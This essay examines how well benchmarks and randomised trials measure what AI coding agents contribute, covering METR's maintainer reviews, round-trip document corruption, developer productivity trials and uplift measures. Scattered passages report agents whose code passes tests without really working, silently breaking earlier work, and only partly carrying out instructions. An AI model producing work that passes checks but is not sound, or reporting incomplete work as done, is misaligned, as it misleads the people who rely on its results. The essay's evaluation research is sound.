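A score from hidden tests also leaves out the effort of finding what is missing. The evaluator knows which 20% is missing, but the developer, or an agent asked to repair its own work, has to find it. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026), coding agents repaired between a tenth and a third of the failures when told only that their work had failed, and between a quarter and a half when the message also named the failing test.

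An experimenter could directly measure how much time an agent's unfinished work saves by giving it to one group of developers, giving another group an empty file, and timing both until the job was done. A score would be useful to the extent that it predicted the difference in time.

### Would a maintainer merge it?

In a March 2026 study, METR compared all-or-nothing scoring with the judgment of the people it is meant to stand in for. METR had four active maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified (two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest) review 296 pull requests that AI models had written for 95 of the benchmark's issues. The benchmark's automated grader had passed 265 of these. METR included the other 31, which had failed, to see how often the grader rejects good work. Those 31 covered 27 issues, and the grader had rejected good work on only one of them.

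METR uploaded the changes to private copies of the projects and did not tell the maintainers who wrote each one. The maintainers accepted each pull request or asked for changes, gave a reason, and rated how close the work was to being mergeable, from 0% to 100%. METR told them to ignore missing tests, since nobody had prompted the agents to write proper ones.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written pull requests that the projects had already merged. They accepted only 68%, although they rated the pull requests about 90% complete on average and rated about 85% of them at least 80% complete. This suggests that yes-or-no verdicts are noisy for nearly finished work, because small differences in taste can change the outcome. This is a good reason to record a progress rating as well.

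METR therefore divided the maintainers' merge rates for AI work by 68%, so that a model whose changes they accepted as often as human-written ones would score 100%. The models passed the automated tests on roughly 56% of their attempts, but the maintainers would have merged only about 21%, an average gap of 34.9 percentage points. The adjustment reduced the gap to 24.2 points. Even after the adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests.

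The adjustment depends on just 47 human pull requests, and METR's error margins leave out the uncertainty in that baseline. With a sample that small, the true acceptance rate for human work could plausibly be 55% or 80%. The adjusted gap would be about 18 points at 55% and about 30 at 80%, which is substantial in either case.

Even when METR counted any change rated at least 80% complete as a success, the AI's results were roughly half of what the automated grader indicated. The maintainers' strictness about finishing touches therefore does not fully explain the gap.

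METR sorted the rejections by their main reason:

- The code did not fix the issue, or had bugs of its own.
- It fixed the issue but broke something else.
- Its quality was poor, for example because it was wordy or ignored the project's conventions.
- The maintainer had not documented a reason.

Rejected changes need very different amounts of further work. A maintainer can often correct a change that ignores the naming conventions in minutes, while one that misunderstands the issue may have to be discarded. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* stresses that many of the rejections were for functional errors, not style. The reasons for rejection also varied between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more cases where its code passed without really working. Most of the progress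 from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was in code quality, where GPT-5 was weaker than the Anthropic models.

METR asked the maintainers how long each review took and how long they would need to write the change from scratch, but not how long they would need to repair the agent's version. The study therefore cannot show how many of the rejected changes would still have saved time.

METR lists several limits of its study. The agents had one attempt and could not respond to the maintainers' comments, as a human contributor normally would. METR therefore does not claim that they were incapable of producing mergeable work, and it thinks better prompting could fix many of the quality problems. The maintainers worked on old issues without the projects' usual automatic checks, and may have recognised some of the human changes. The newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is now more than a year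 old, and today's agents might do considerably better. METR also found that merge rates rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores. It considers this evidence weak because the difference shrinks to 4.1 points, well within the margin of error, if only the leading model of each period is counted.

The issues were also small. The average human fix in the sample changed about 17 lines, whereas the median reference solution in *ExpertCrowd-SWE* changes 471. According to Vrdoljak and colleagues, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark the sample came from in February 2026, after finding material problems in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of the 138 tasks it audited, and signs that models had memorised solutions. OpenAI's audit and the panel of maintainers separately showed that a pass on this benchmark doesn't mean the work is finished.

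### When later work damages finished parts

In a long task, an agent can break parts it finished earlier, but the scoring discussed so far treats finished parts as permanently finished. Suppose the developer asks for the right columns on Monday and faster downloads on Tuesday, and the agent speeds up the code by dropping one of the columns. An evaluator who awarded points for the columns on Monday and didn't recheck them would miss the loss.

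*OSWorld 2.0* scores the final state against all of a task's checkpoints, about 27 on average, so an agent gets no points for work it later undid. In *TheAgentCompany*, some checks use the record of the agent's actions instead, so an agent can keep those points. *DeliverBench* (2026), a benchmark of multi-stage professional projects, also subtracts points for specific kinds of damage.

Such damage is common. In *TensorBench* (2026), coding agents' changes broke previously passing tests 16.1% to 36.7% of the time, depending on the model. Codex 5.4 had the highest rate even though it passed more tasks than the version before it, so a higher pass rate can come with more damage. *DocOps* (2026) found that agents editing office documents often completed the edit but destroyed formulas, validation rules or styles elsewhere in the file.

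Cuadron and Gupta studied what happens as such faults accumulate. They gave ten coding agents chains of 20 requests, each building on the code from the previous one, and never told the agents whether their work had passed. On average, the agents completed about 74% of the requests when they received them, but only 51% of the chains ended with every test passing. In 23% to 43% of the attempts, depending on the model, a later request broke a test that had passed earlier.

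A request that started from broken code failed about twice as often as one that started from clean code. Part of this gap would arise because some chains are harder, but agents also failed these requests 9 to 19 percentage points more often than the same requests when they started from the human developers' code. An early fault can therefore do more damage than its share of the points suggests. In *FeatureArc* (2026), where agents extended their own features in several stages, they missed an earlier error about 95% of the time.

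### Doing and undoing an edit

*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measures damage without requiring a known correct result for each edit. The paper has a model make a change and then, in a separate session, try to reverse it. In one task, the model splits a charity's accounting ledger into a file for each expense category, then merges the files back into one in date order. If it makes no mistakes, the final ledger matches the original.

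Each workflow consists of ten of these round trips in a row, or 20 interactions. After each round trip, a program compares the document with the original and gives a score from 0 to 100. The comparison depends on the type of document. For a recipe, the ingredients and the steps count for 40% each and the tips for 20%, and writing "0.2 kg" for "200 g" does not lower the score. The benchmark has 310 sets of documents and tasks across 52 fields of work, and the researchers tested 19 models.

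| Model | After 2 interactions | After 10 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 |
| GPT-5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 |

The top three models lost an average of 25 points over 20 interactions, and the average loss across all 19 models was about 50. Results on short tests did not reliably predict results on long ones. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 scored almost the same after two interactions but were 16 points apart after 20. In a longer experiment, GPT-5.4 fell from 72.9 after 20 interactions to 58.7 after 100, so the losses slowed but did not stop.

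Most of the damage came from a few bad steps, although the averages make it look gradual. Critical failures, defined as round trips that lower the score by at least 10 points, account for about 80% of all losses. With GPT-5.4, 55% of the workflows had at least one. A person who delegates a single workflow is therefore likely to get back either a document in fairly good condition or one with a serious fault, and the average of 71.5 describes neither very well. Weaker models mostly delete content, while the strongest mostly alter it, and a wrong figure in a ledger is probably harder to spot than a missing page.

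Python code was the main exception, with 17 of the 19 models preserving it almost perfectly. The four GPT models tested with tools for reading and writing files and running code scored 6 points lower on average than they did without them, though the researchers used a basic setup. Scores were also lower on larger documents. After 20 interactions, GPT-5.4 scored 91.4 on documents of about 1,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process) and 59.9 on those of about 10,000.

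The test cannot show whether a model did the requested edit well. A model that splits only half of the ledger has less to put back together, so it may score better than one that attempts the whole job. In a sample of more than 12,000 steps, an AI judge found that models had carried out only part of the instruction in about one in six. The test also covers only reversible edits to documents, and the model cannot ask questions or receive corrections. The loss that the paper describes as 25% of the document's content is a loss of 25 points on a weighted score, in which a single wrong quantity can count heavily.

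Microsoft Research's follow-up to the paper, *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, puts the loss for strong models at roughly 19% to 34% over 20 interactions, and under 1% on average for Python. The researchers describe the benchmark as a diagnostic stress test that does not measure overall ability, task success or what users get out of the work. They also point out that commercial systems can reduce the damage with checks between steps and tools built for the type of document.

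The figures therefore describe an extreme form of delegation, in which nobody looks at the document between the first request and the twentieth. If the shop developer opened the file on Tuesday, she would probably notice a missing column, but she might well miss a change to one price in ten thousand.

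## What do randomised completion-time trials with coding agents show?

A score for finished work doesn't measure how long the person spent on it or how long they would have taken without the agent. A randomised trial estimates the time without the agent by randomly choosing which tasks allow AI and timing the ones that don't.

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, had developers list real issues from projects they already worked on. The developers forecast how long each issue would take with and without AI, and a simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on it. They submitted a pull request, made the changes the reviewer asked for, and reported how long they had worked before and after the review. The reported times therefore included rework up to the merge, a stricter standard than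 passing automated tests, since maintainers often rejected changes that had passed. The forecasts also let the researchers correct for chance differences in difficulty between the two groups of issues.

Developers who were allowed to use AI could still choose not to, so the trial compares having the option to delegate with not having it. A developer who always picked the quicker way would be no slower on average with the option, apart from the time spent deciding. If issues take longer when AI is allowed, developers must be delegating work they would have finished sooner themselves, or wanting something other than speed.

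### Slower with AI, but sure they were faster

The trial ran from February to June 2025. Its 16 developers had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. The developers earned \$150 an hour and completed 246 issues, which took two hours on average. Most of the developers used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

| | Change in completion time with AI allowed |
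|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | −39% |
| Forecast by machine-learning experts | −38% |
| Forecast by the developers before the coin flip | −24% |
| Estimate by the developers after the trial | −20% |
| Measured | +19% (interval +2% to +39%) |

An issue that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took about 119 with it, but the developers afterwards believed it had taken about 80. They forecast completion times reasonably well, with correlations to the actual times of 0.64 when AI was allowed and 0.59 when it was not. But a decision to delegate depends on the difference between the times with and without AI, and they got the direction of that difference wrong. Using the tools for months did not correct this error, probably because nobody saw both times for the same issue.

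The slowdown is out of date because agents have improved greatly since early 2025. The gap between what people believed and what was measured is still a reason to be cautious about judging delegation by asking people how much time they saved.

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five, though they caution that the evidence for each is only suggestive. Several fit the cost formula for delegating a subtask. The developers knew their code well enough to work quickly by hand, and using AI slowed them down more on the issues they knew best. The AI lacked unwritten knowledge about the projects, which limits what any briefing can achieve. It was also unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code. Screen recordings of 74 issues show that when developers could use AI,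 they spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it prompting, waiting, reviewing and sitting idle.

Measured by time alone, these developers over-delegated. Some said that working with AI took less effort, and a slower but easier route can be reasonable, although they also thought it was faster. Some said the experiment had led them to use AI too much, but they slowed down about as much as the others. Developers also produced 47% more lines of code per forecast hour on issues where AI was allowed. They may have spent some of the extra time doing more, or the code may have been wordier.

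In a commentary on the trial, Willison, a software developer, attributed the slowdown to a steep learning curve. More than half of the participants had never used Cursor, and the one developer with over 50 hours of experience with it did speed up. Nate Rush, one of the researchers, replied that earlier studies had found speed-ups among people with no more experience than these participants. He added that developers who use AI heavily may become worse at working without it. A trial would then find a larger speed-up even if the AI were no better.

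This makes the time a task takes by hand ambiguous. When the shop developer decides what to delegate this afternoon, she needs to know how long she would take today, with whatever skill she has left. To judge whether years of delegating have served her well, an evaluator would need to know how long she would have taken had she kept practising, which no trial that starts after she has adopted AI can measure.

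### What the average hides

A 19% slowdown does not mean that AI slowed the developers down on most issues. Suppose a developer has three tasks, with these invented times in minutes:

| Task | By hand | With the agent, case A | With the agent, case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 40 | 50 | 90 |
| Two | 60 | 70 | 50 |
| Three | 80 | 90 | 70 |
| Average | 60 | 70 | 70 |

In case A the agent is slower on every task, so she should do everything herself. In case B it is faster on two of the three, so she should keep the first and delegate the others, which takes 160 minutes instead of 180. The times with the agent are 50, 70 and 90 minutes in both cases, but in a different order. A trial that times each task either with or without the agent shows how each set of times is distributed, but not which times belong to the same task, so its results can't distinguish the two cases.

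Lijo (2026) reanalysed the early-2025 trial's public data in *Counting the Bandages* and found that the completion times are consistent with AI having helped on anywhere between 3% and 82% of the issues. The trial can be used to estimate AI's average effect on these developers, but with so wide a range it provides very little evidence about how many of their decisions to use AI were mistakes.

Even the average depends on how it is calculated. The 19% is roughly the proportional increase in time on a typical issue. In the same data, the increase in total hours is 24%, or 34% without correcting for the forecasts, which were somewhat longer for the issues with AI allowed (116 minutes against 106). Using a method better suited to only 16 developers, Lijo also found that the interval around the 19% just includes zero.

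Smaller effects need far larger trials. Lijo estimates that detecting a 10% change would take about 1,350 issues. At two hours each and \$150 an hour, pay would come to roughly \$400,000, and the trial would estimate only the average effect across all kinds of task. Finding out which kinds are worth handing over would require a sample of about that size for each.

### The tasks developers held back

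A second trial began in August 2025. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes its problems as well as its results. The trial had 57 developers, ten of them from the early-2025 trial, and covered more than 800 tasks in 143 code repositories. It paid the developers \$50 an hour.

| Developers | Change in time with AI allowed | Interval |
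|---|---|---|
| Ten from the early-2025 trial | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new recruits | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both estimates point to a speed-up, but both intervals include zero. For the returning developers, Lijo reports a larger estimate for total hours, −25%.

METR (2026), which ran both trials, considers these figures an unreliable guide to AI's real effect, mainly because of who took part and which tasks they submitted. More developers than before said they would not want to do half of their work without AI, even for pay, so the trial lost people who expected the most from AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. The lower pay probably made these selection problems worse.

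An invented example shows how large the distortion could be. Suppose a developer has 100 tasks that each take an hour by hand. The agent cuts 70 of them to 57 minutes and the other 30 to 15 minutes, saving 26% of her time overall. If she recognises those 30 tasks and keeps them out of the trial, researchers will measure a saving of 5%, however carefully they randomise the rest.

Tasks that developers submitted but never finished cause a similar problem. Some developers were less likely to complete a task when they were randomly assigned to work without AI, and one completed none of the tasks assigned this way. If three tasks would take a developer one, two and nine hours without AI, the average is four hours. If she gives up on the longest, the average for the tasks she finishes is an hour and a half, which makes working without AI look much faster than it is.

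The missing tasks are a bigger problem for judging delegation than the lack of precision. Developers held back the tasks they felt surest about delegating, which left tasks they were willing to do with or without an agent, where the choice was probably closer. One would expect a small average saving on those tasks even if agents save a great deal of time elsewhere. The trial therefore gives some evidence about borderline decisions but none about the tasks developers were confident in delegating.

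METR concludes that its estimates are probably a lower bound on the real effect. This seems likely, but it assumes that developers were roughly right about the tasks they held back, and the early-2025 developers were also confident but wrong. METR warns that developers' reports of very large speed-ups can be quite unreliable. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses the early-2025 data and excludes the later trial, citing selective task submission and unreliable time reports.

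Selection probably already affected the early-2025 trial, though to a lesser degree. People who rely heavily on AI may have been less willing to join. The researchers also asked developers to break up any issue that would take more than two hours, so nobody had to decide whether to delegate a two-day job whole.

### Whose time counts when several agents run at once?

Some developers in the later trial found it hard to say how long a task had taken, because they worked on something unrelated while an agent ran. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) lists this as one reason the method no longer works well.

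Suppose the shop developer hands over three jobs that would each take her 60 minutes by hand. She spends five minutes briefing an agent on each, one after another. Each agent runs for 40 minutes, and she then spends ten minutes reviewing each result. She finishes the last review 75 minutes after she started.

| What she records | Minutes per job | Apparent saving |
|---|---|---|
| Time from the start of a job to its end | 60 | 0% |
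| Length of the whole session, divided by three | 25 | 58% |
| Time she spent on briefing and review | 15 | 75% |

All three records were kept honestly, but the jobs overlap, so adding up their individual times counts the same minutes more than once. The right figure is about 15 minutes if she spent the half-hour between her last briefing and her first review answering customers' emails, and 25 if she spent it watching the agents work. Even 15 may be too low, because switching between jobs takes time that she might not record under either one.

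Time spent working by hand has no such ambiguity, so the error affects only the times recorded with agents. A trial can avoid it by forbidding people from running agents in parallel, but then it measures a way of working that many of them have given up. Recording active time is better, though it takes software or an observer. Some researchers use transcripts of agent sessions instead, and a study in METR's *Notes* used 5,305 of them to put an upper bound on the gains.

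### Do developers know what to hand over?

Participants in both trials made forecasts before randomisation, which provides a rare test of whether people can tell which tasks are worth delegating. If they can, AI should save the most time on the tasks where they expected it to save the most.

In the blog post *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, TFD (2026) ran this test on the public data from the later trial. Allowing AI shortened tasks by 6% overall, by 12% where developers had forecast that it would save them at least an hour, and by 5% on the rest. The developers seem to have had some idea of where the agent would help.

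The developers still greatly overestimated how much time AI would save. At the average saving of 12%, a task would have to take about eight hours by hand for AI to save an hour, so on most of these tasks the saving was probably well below the forecast. A developer who expected AI to cut a two-hour task to one hour would have saved about 14 minutes at the average rate. People with beliefs like these could rank their tasks sensibly and still delegate too many of them, because the time needed for briefing and review could be small compared with an hour but large compared with 15 minutes.

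Even the evidence for the ranking is thin. TFD first tried another way of splitting the tasks, got odd results, and then picked a cut-off that tended to give a larger contrast. The analysis reports no uncertainty intervals, so the gap between 12% and 5% could be noise. The cut-off also favours long tasks, since nobody can save an hour on a 50-minute task. If AI helps more with long tasks, the same pattern would appear even if the developers had no insight. In the early-2025 data, Lijo found little sign that the effect of AI changed with a task's forecast length, although this may not hold for later tools.

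The tasks that developers kept out of the trial also limit this test. They presumably had the largest forecast savings, so the trial is missing the upper end of the range that the test depends on. TFD made a rough allowance for this by assuming that half of the relevant tasks and developers were missing and that these resembled the most favourable cases in the data. These assumptions were chosen to lean high, and they gave a speed-up of about 20%. An easy improvement would be to have developers list and forecast the tasks they keep out of a trial. Nobody would have to do those tasks without AI, and researchers would at least know how many there were and what the developers expected.

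### Giving everyone the same task

METR has proposed several replacements for its design, including questionnaires, observational data and tests of agents working alone. Three of the proposals are still experiments on people, and each fixes one problem but introduces another.

| Design | What it fixes | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Short, intense trials, perhaps with higher pay | Fewer people refuse or leave tasks undone | Work that takes days is hard to include |
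| The same set tasks for everyone | Nobody can hold a task back | Nobody chooses which tasks are worth delegating |
| AI for all of a person's tasks or for none | Holding back single tasks matters less | People who dislike working without AI stay away, and small effects are harder to detect |

In *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?*, Fares and Herbold (2026) followed four engineers who program industrial robots at a German company on two "focus days", eight weeks apart. On each day the engineers worked through six types of task from their normal work, such as reversing a robot's path or finding planted errors, with time limits of 30 to 60 minutes. They did half the tasks with a coding agent and half without, then swapped halves on the second day, when the tasks were similar but not identical. One engineer missed the second day.

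| | With the agent | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Finished in time, day one | 3 of 12 | 9 of 12 |
| Finished in time, day two | 1 of 9 | 5 of 9 |
| Average rating for working correctly, day one (of 5) | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| Average rating for working correctly, day two (of 5) | 1.8 | 2.3 |

The agent did well on only one type of task, writing many near-identical movement routines. These results are a poor guide to what agents in general can do, because the company's data could not leave its premises and the agent had to run on an open-weight model on a single local graphics processor. The team lead who rated the work knew which solutions had involved the agent. The study had only four engineers, so the researchers make no claim beyond this case.

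The chat records are more useful because they show why the engineers did badly. They passed every change to the agent, even adding or removing a comma. Each request led it to regenerate large parts of the code, and over long conversations it moved away from solutions that had been nearly right. Its first answers were often a good starting point, so the engineers would probably have done better to make the small corrections by hand, though no one in the study tried this. An evaluator who saw only the completion times would conclude that the tasks were unsuitable for the agent, but the chat records suggest that the engineers over-delegated tiny subtasks that took more effort to describe than to do.

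Experience with AI seems to have mattered more than experience with robots. On the second day, the only engineer to finish a task with the agent was the one who used AI almost daily. That task took 15 minutes, compared with 18 for a similar task done by hand on the first day. The engineer with 14 years in robot programming finished nothing with the agent that day. Fares and Herbold conclude that trials of this kind should follow people over time, since a single day mostly shows how beginners perform.

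Time limits can hide differences in speed. All seven attempts at the documentation task, with and without the agent, ran to the 30-minute limit, so researchers can't tell from the times which way was faster. They have to rely instead on how many people finished and how good the work was.

Assigned tasks give clearer answers when most people can finish them. *Does AI Save Time on Product Design?* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants did three design tasks. Averaged over the tasks, they took 20% less time with AI, with no significant difference in average completion rates. The savings were 27% on one task and 32% on another, so the average depends on which tasks the researchers included, and a trial built from tasks that suit agents will show that delegating saves time.

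### Trials without a no-AI group

People's reluctance to work without AI affects set-task trials too, because participants can quietly use it anyway. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) therefore gave everyone some AI. They randomly assigned 54 computer-science students either an agent that edited their code or a chatbot that offered only short, generic snippets, and had them all build the same small browser game within 50 minutes. The agent group finished faster and met more of the requirements. But timing only the first submission would have missed that this group understood their code much less well, and that their advantage mostly disappeared when everyone had to extend their own game without the agent.

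The comparison shows what an agent adds to a chatbot, but not whether the students should have delegated the game at all. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) is similarly narrow because it compares two AI models. Uplift is the factor by which access to AI raises a person's speed or the value of the work produced. In this pilot, participants had eight hours of active time to make a model-training script run faster, and were randomly assigned Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8.

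Counting active time avoids the problem of overlapping jobs, and nobody has to give up AI. But a ratio between two models cannot show whether either one is faster than working without AI. If people had worked half as fast with Opus 4.6 as by hand, they would still have been slightly slower with Fable 5 than with no AI. That is very unlikely for these models, but ruling it out requires other evidence.

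These results also do not combine into one estimate. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), a systematic review of research on AI coding assistants, found that studies define task completion time so differently that readers can usually compare only whether it improved or worsened, not by how much. Some researchers time people with a clock and others ask people to rate their own speed, and either measure may cover a whole task or only part of it.

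Researchers can give AI access to some people and not others, then measure what each group produces over several months without asking anyone to submit tasks. Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) reports such a trial of the company's own product. Anthropic recruited researchers who had not yet adopted coding agents, randomly chose 400 to receive two months of Claude Code, and surveyed them and a control group over six months. Those given access started 14% more empirical projects than the control group but had not submitted or posted more papers.

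This design counts work that people would have held back from a task-by-task trial, as well as work they would never have started without an agent. But it measures the effect of offering access, and many people in both groups decided for themselves whether to use AI. Of those with access, 34% used AI for cleaning data, compared with 25% of the control group, and the gaps for analysis (42% against 35%) and robustness checks (39% against 28%) were similarly small. The free access therefore probably changed the habits of only a minority, and a large effect on them could look modest in the average. Anthropic also recruited only people who had not yet started using agents, which excluded the most committed delegators, as METR's later trial had done unintentionally.

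## Can people save time and still hand over the wrong work?

In Anthropic's trial, the researchers who received Claude Code started more projects than the control group. That is a gain only if the extra projects were worth starting. The cost formula for delegating a subtask can't show whether they were, because it compares delegating with doing the work by hand and so assumes that somebody would do the work either way.

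Suppose the shop developer thinks of a page that would show the support team which hours bring the most orders. It would take her 60 minutes by hand, or 31 with the agent and a deep review, the same as the export code. Delegating saves 29 minutes. But if the page is worth only 20 minutes of her time to the shop, she loses 11 minutes by having it built at all. If $v$ is the value of the finished work in minutes of her time, delegating pays only when

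$$C < \min(h, v)$$

Customers need the export code, so $v$ is far above $h$ and the old rule still works. The best choice for the chart page is to skip it, so an evaluator who calculates the gap to the best division has to include dropping the task as an option. Timing can reveal $C$ and, with a good comparison, $h$, but not $v$.

### Three measures of uplift

In a May 2026 note, METR distinguishes three meanings of uplift. It defines "old tasks" as what a person would do on a typical day before AI was available, and "new tasks" as what they choose to do once it is, including anything they still do by hand.

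- Uplift on old tasks is how many times longer the old tasks take without AI than with it.
- Uplift on new tasks is the same ratio for the new tasks.
- Uplift in value is how many times more valuable the person's output becomes once they have rearranged their day around AI.

If $t^0_j$ and $t^1_j$ are the times that task $j$ takes without and with AI, and $x^0_j$ and $x^1_j$ are how often the person does it before and after, the two time measures are

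$$\text{old} = \frac{\sum_j t^0_j x^0_j}{\sum_j t^1_j x^0_j} \qquad \text{new} = \frac{\sum_j t^0_j x^1_j}{\sum_j t^1_j x^1_j}$$

METR gives the example of an engineer who works eight hours a day writing documents and pull requests, each of which takes an hour without AI. AI halves the time for a pull request but doesn't speed up documents. The engineer still spends four hours a day on each, so they still write four documents but go from four pull requests to eight. The old day's work takes six hours with AI instead of eight, an uplift of 33%. The new day's work takes eight hours with AI instead of 12, an uplift of 50%.

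METR supposes that value equals the square root of the product of documents and pull requests, so the engineer needs some of both to produce any value. In a more extreme case, a pull request takes five hours without AI and one hour with it.

| Measure | Pull requests twice as fast | Pull requests five times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Uplift on old tasks | 8 h against 6 h: +33% | 8 h against 4.8 h: +67% |
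| Uplift in value | 5.66 against 4: +41% | 4 against 1.79: +124% |
| Uplift on new tasks | 12 h against 8 h: +50% | 24 h against 8 h: +200% |

In both cases, value lies between the two time measures for the same reason. With AI, the engineer in the milder case could finish the old work in six hours and use the other two to do a third more of everything. Value therefore rises by at least a third, and by more if a better mix of work exists. Before AI, the engineer could have done two-thirds of the new day's work in eight hours but chose the old work instead, so those two-thirds can't have been worth more than the old work. The new output is therefore worth at most one and a half times the old.

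The measures differ more as the agent gets faster at some tasks. In the extreme case, the engineer could truthfully report that today's work would have taken three times as long without AI, while producing a little over twice the value. Randomised trials probably give a result between the two time measures, because developers submit tasks without knowing whether they will be allowed to use AI.

### When the order can reverse

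Cunningham and Whitfill (2026) prove the ordering in *Formal Uplift*, adapting a classic economic result about price indices. The proof assumes that the person has a fixed amount of time, chooses the most valuable mix of tasks, gets twice the value from doing twice as much of everything, and has accurate beliefs about how much AI speeds up each task.

METR lists several ways these assumptions fail. People allocate their time by the speed-up they perceive, which may differ from the actual speed-up. They may spend hours on a tool now because they expect it to help later. Employers find it hard to reward only productivity, and there is no standard way to split a day into tasks. METR accepts that such factors could make uplift lower on new tasks than on old ones.

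Suppose the engineer in the milder example wrongly believes that AI also speeds up documents, and fills the day with seven documents and two pull requests. That work would have taken nine hours without AI, so uplift on new tasks is 12.5%, well below the 33% on old tasks. The engineer saves an hour, but the value produced, by METR's formula, falls from 4 before AI to about 3.7.

People often think AI saves time when it doesn't. The developers in the early-2025 trial thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) compared people's predictions with the time participants took with and without a chatbot. On the simple versions of its tasks, people predicted that the chatbot would save time, but participants took longer with it.

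### Cadillac tasks

METR uses the name "Cadillac task" for work that a person does only because AI has made it quick, and that adds much less value than the time saved on it would suggest. In an example from Cunningham and Whitfill, one of them began building personal apps with Claude Code once Claude Opus 4.5 could produce a working app in one go. Work that would have taken months now took minutes, but they argue against calling this a massive increase in productivity. He had written almost no personal software before, which is evidence that he didn't value it much relative to the time it took.

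A Microsoft developer's account shows how much time savings can be overstated. Choudhuri, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*, asked developers what AI let them do at work that they couldn't do before. This developer had spent an hour using AI to automate tedious web portal updates that would have taken 80 hours by hand. The developer would never have spent those 80 hours, and thought even the 30 hours needed to write the automation without AI would have been too many. So the updates were worth less than 30 hours to the developer, and presumably more than one. The real gain was therefore between zero and 29 hours, not the 79 hours saved relative to doing the updates by hand.

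Work that people would not otherwise have done is a sizeable part of what they do with agents, though nobody has measured it well. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, who estimated that 27% of their work with Claude would not have happened without it. Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* offered answers to this question in bands of 20 points. If Anthropic took the middle of each band, the average could be off by up to ten points even if everybody answered accurately. In Choudhuri and colleagues' sample of 331 developers, 12.7% described work that they could have done before but had never started. This figure doesn't conflict with Anthropic's because it is a share of people's answers to an open question, not a share of work.

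The same problem affects estimates for the whole economy. Tamkin and McCrory (2025) estimated that using Claude raises aggregate productivity by about 17%, because people regularly use it for tasks that make up about 11% of work, weighted by wages, and it cuts the time for those tasks by 80%. METR thinks the figure is probably too high, even though the task list describes jobs as they were before AI, which should lead to an underestimate. A translator's work is a single category on the list, and people may bring Claude the paragraphs it handles fastest, or translate things they would previously have left untranslated. An 80% saving on those is weak evidence about the rest of the category.

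### Estimating the missing hours from transcripts

When people refuse to work without AI, researchers can instead ask a language model how long the same work would have taken. In February 2026 METR tried this on 5,305 Claude Code transcripts, which seven of its technical staff had produced in January. Amy Deng, who developed the method, calculated a "time savings factor" for each person and day in three steps:

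1. GPT-4o summarised what the agent did and kept the code changes in full.
2. GPT-5 read the result and estimated how long an experienced engineer with full context would have needed for the work that succeeded. Its instructions excluded failed and abandoned work, and time spent setting up agents.
3. Deng counted the ten-minute windows in which the person had typed at least one message, and divided the estimate by that time. A window in which the person used several sessions counted once, which avoids the overlap problem that makes self-reported times unreliable.

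The estimated time savings ranged from about 1.5-fold to 13-fold, depending on the person. Deng checked the model's estimates against 34 human ones, most of them from staff judging their own transcripts. The estimates typically agreed to within a factor of two or three, with occasional larger misses, so they are accurate enough to distinguish a tenfold saving from a hundredfold one, but not a twofold saving from a fourfold one.

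Deng calls the result a "soft upper bound" on the real gain. One reason is Cadillac tasks, which people would not have done without AI. Eight of the 34 checks covered one person's pull requests, and 3.5 of those eight were Cadillac tasks. They accounted for about 47% of the estimated unaided time for the eight, so giving them no credit would roughly halve that person's factor. The model also tended to estimate longer times than the humans did. In addition, a factor of 4 during four hours of coding, followed by four hours of meetings with no speedup, averages 2.5 over the day. The bound is soft because someone might gain even more from AI outside Claude Code, though Deng doubts these seven people did.

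Careless checking can look efficient here, as it can in other records of time spent. The instructions tell the model to treat moving on to a new topic without complaint as a sign of success. A developer who finds a fault and spends several messages getting it fixed gets a lower factor.

The most extreme transcripts deserve particular caution. The highest factor, 196, came from a session with two human messages, in which the agent evaluated 23 software tools against a written specification. The model estimated that this would have taken 785 minutes (about 13 hours) by hand. The evaluation may have been very useful, but few people would have spent that long on it, and a person working alone would probably have looked at three or four tools.

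### More than a day's work in a day

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, applied the approach in 2026 to the public code repository for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It had no transcripts, so it used the 7,524 pull requests merged between April 2025 and June 2026. Three language models estimated how long one experienced engineer would need to write each pull request without AI, and Epoch AI took the middle estimate. It then spread those hours over the days when the author recorded changes, and added up each day's hours for 41 core contributors.

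| Quarter | Working days counted | Days with 12+ estimated hours | Days with 24+ estimated hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| April–June 2025 | 101 | 14.9% | 2.0% |
| July–September 2025 | 422 | 7.1% | 0.7% |
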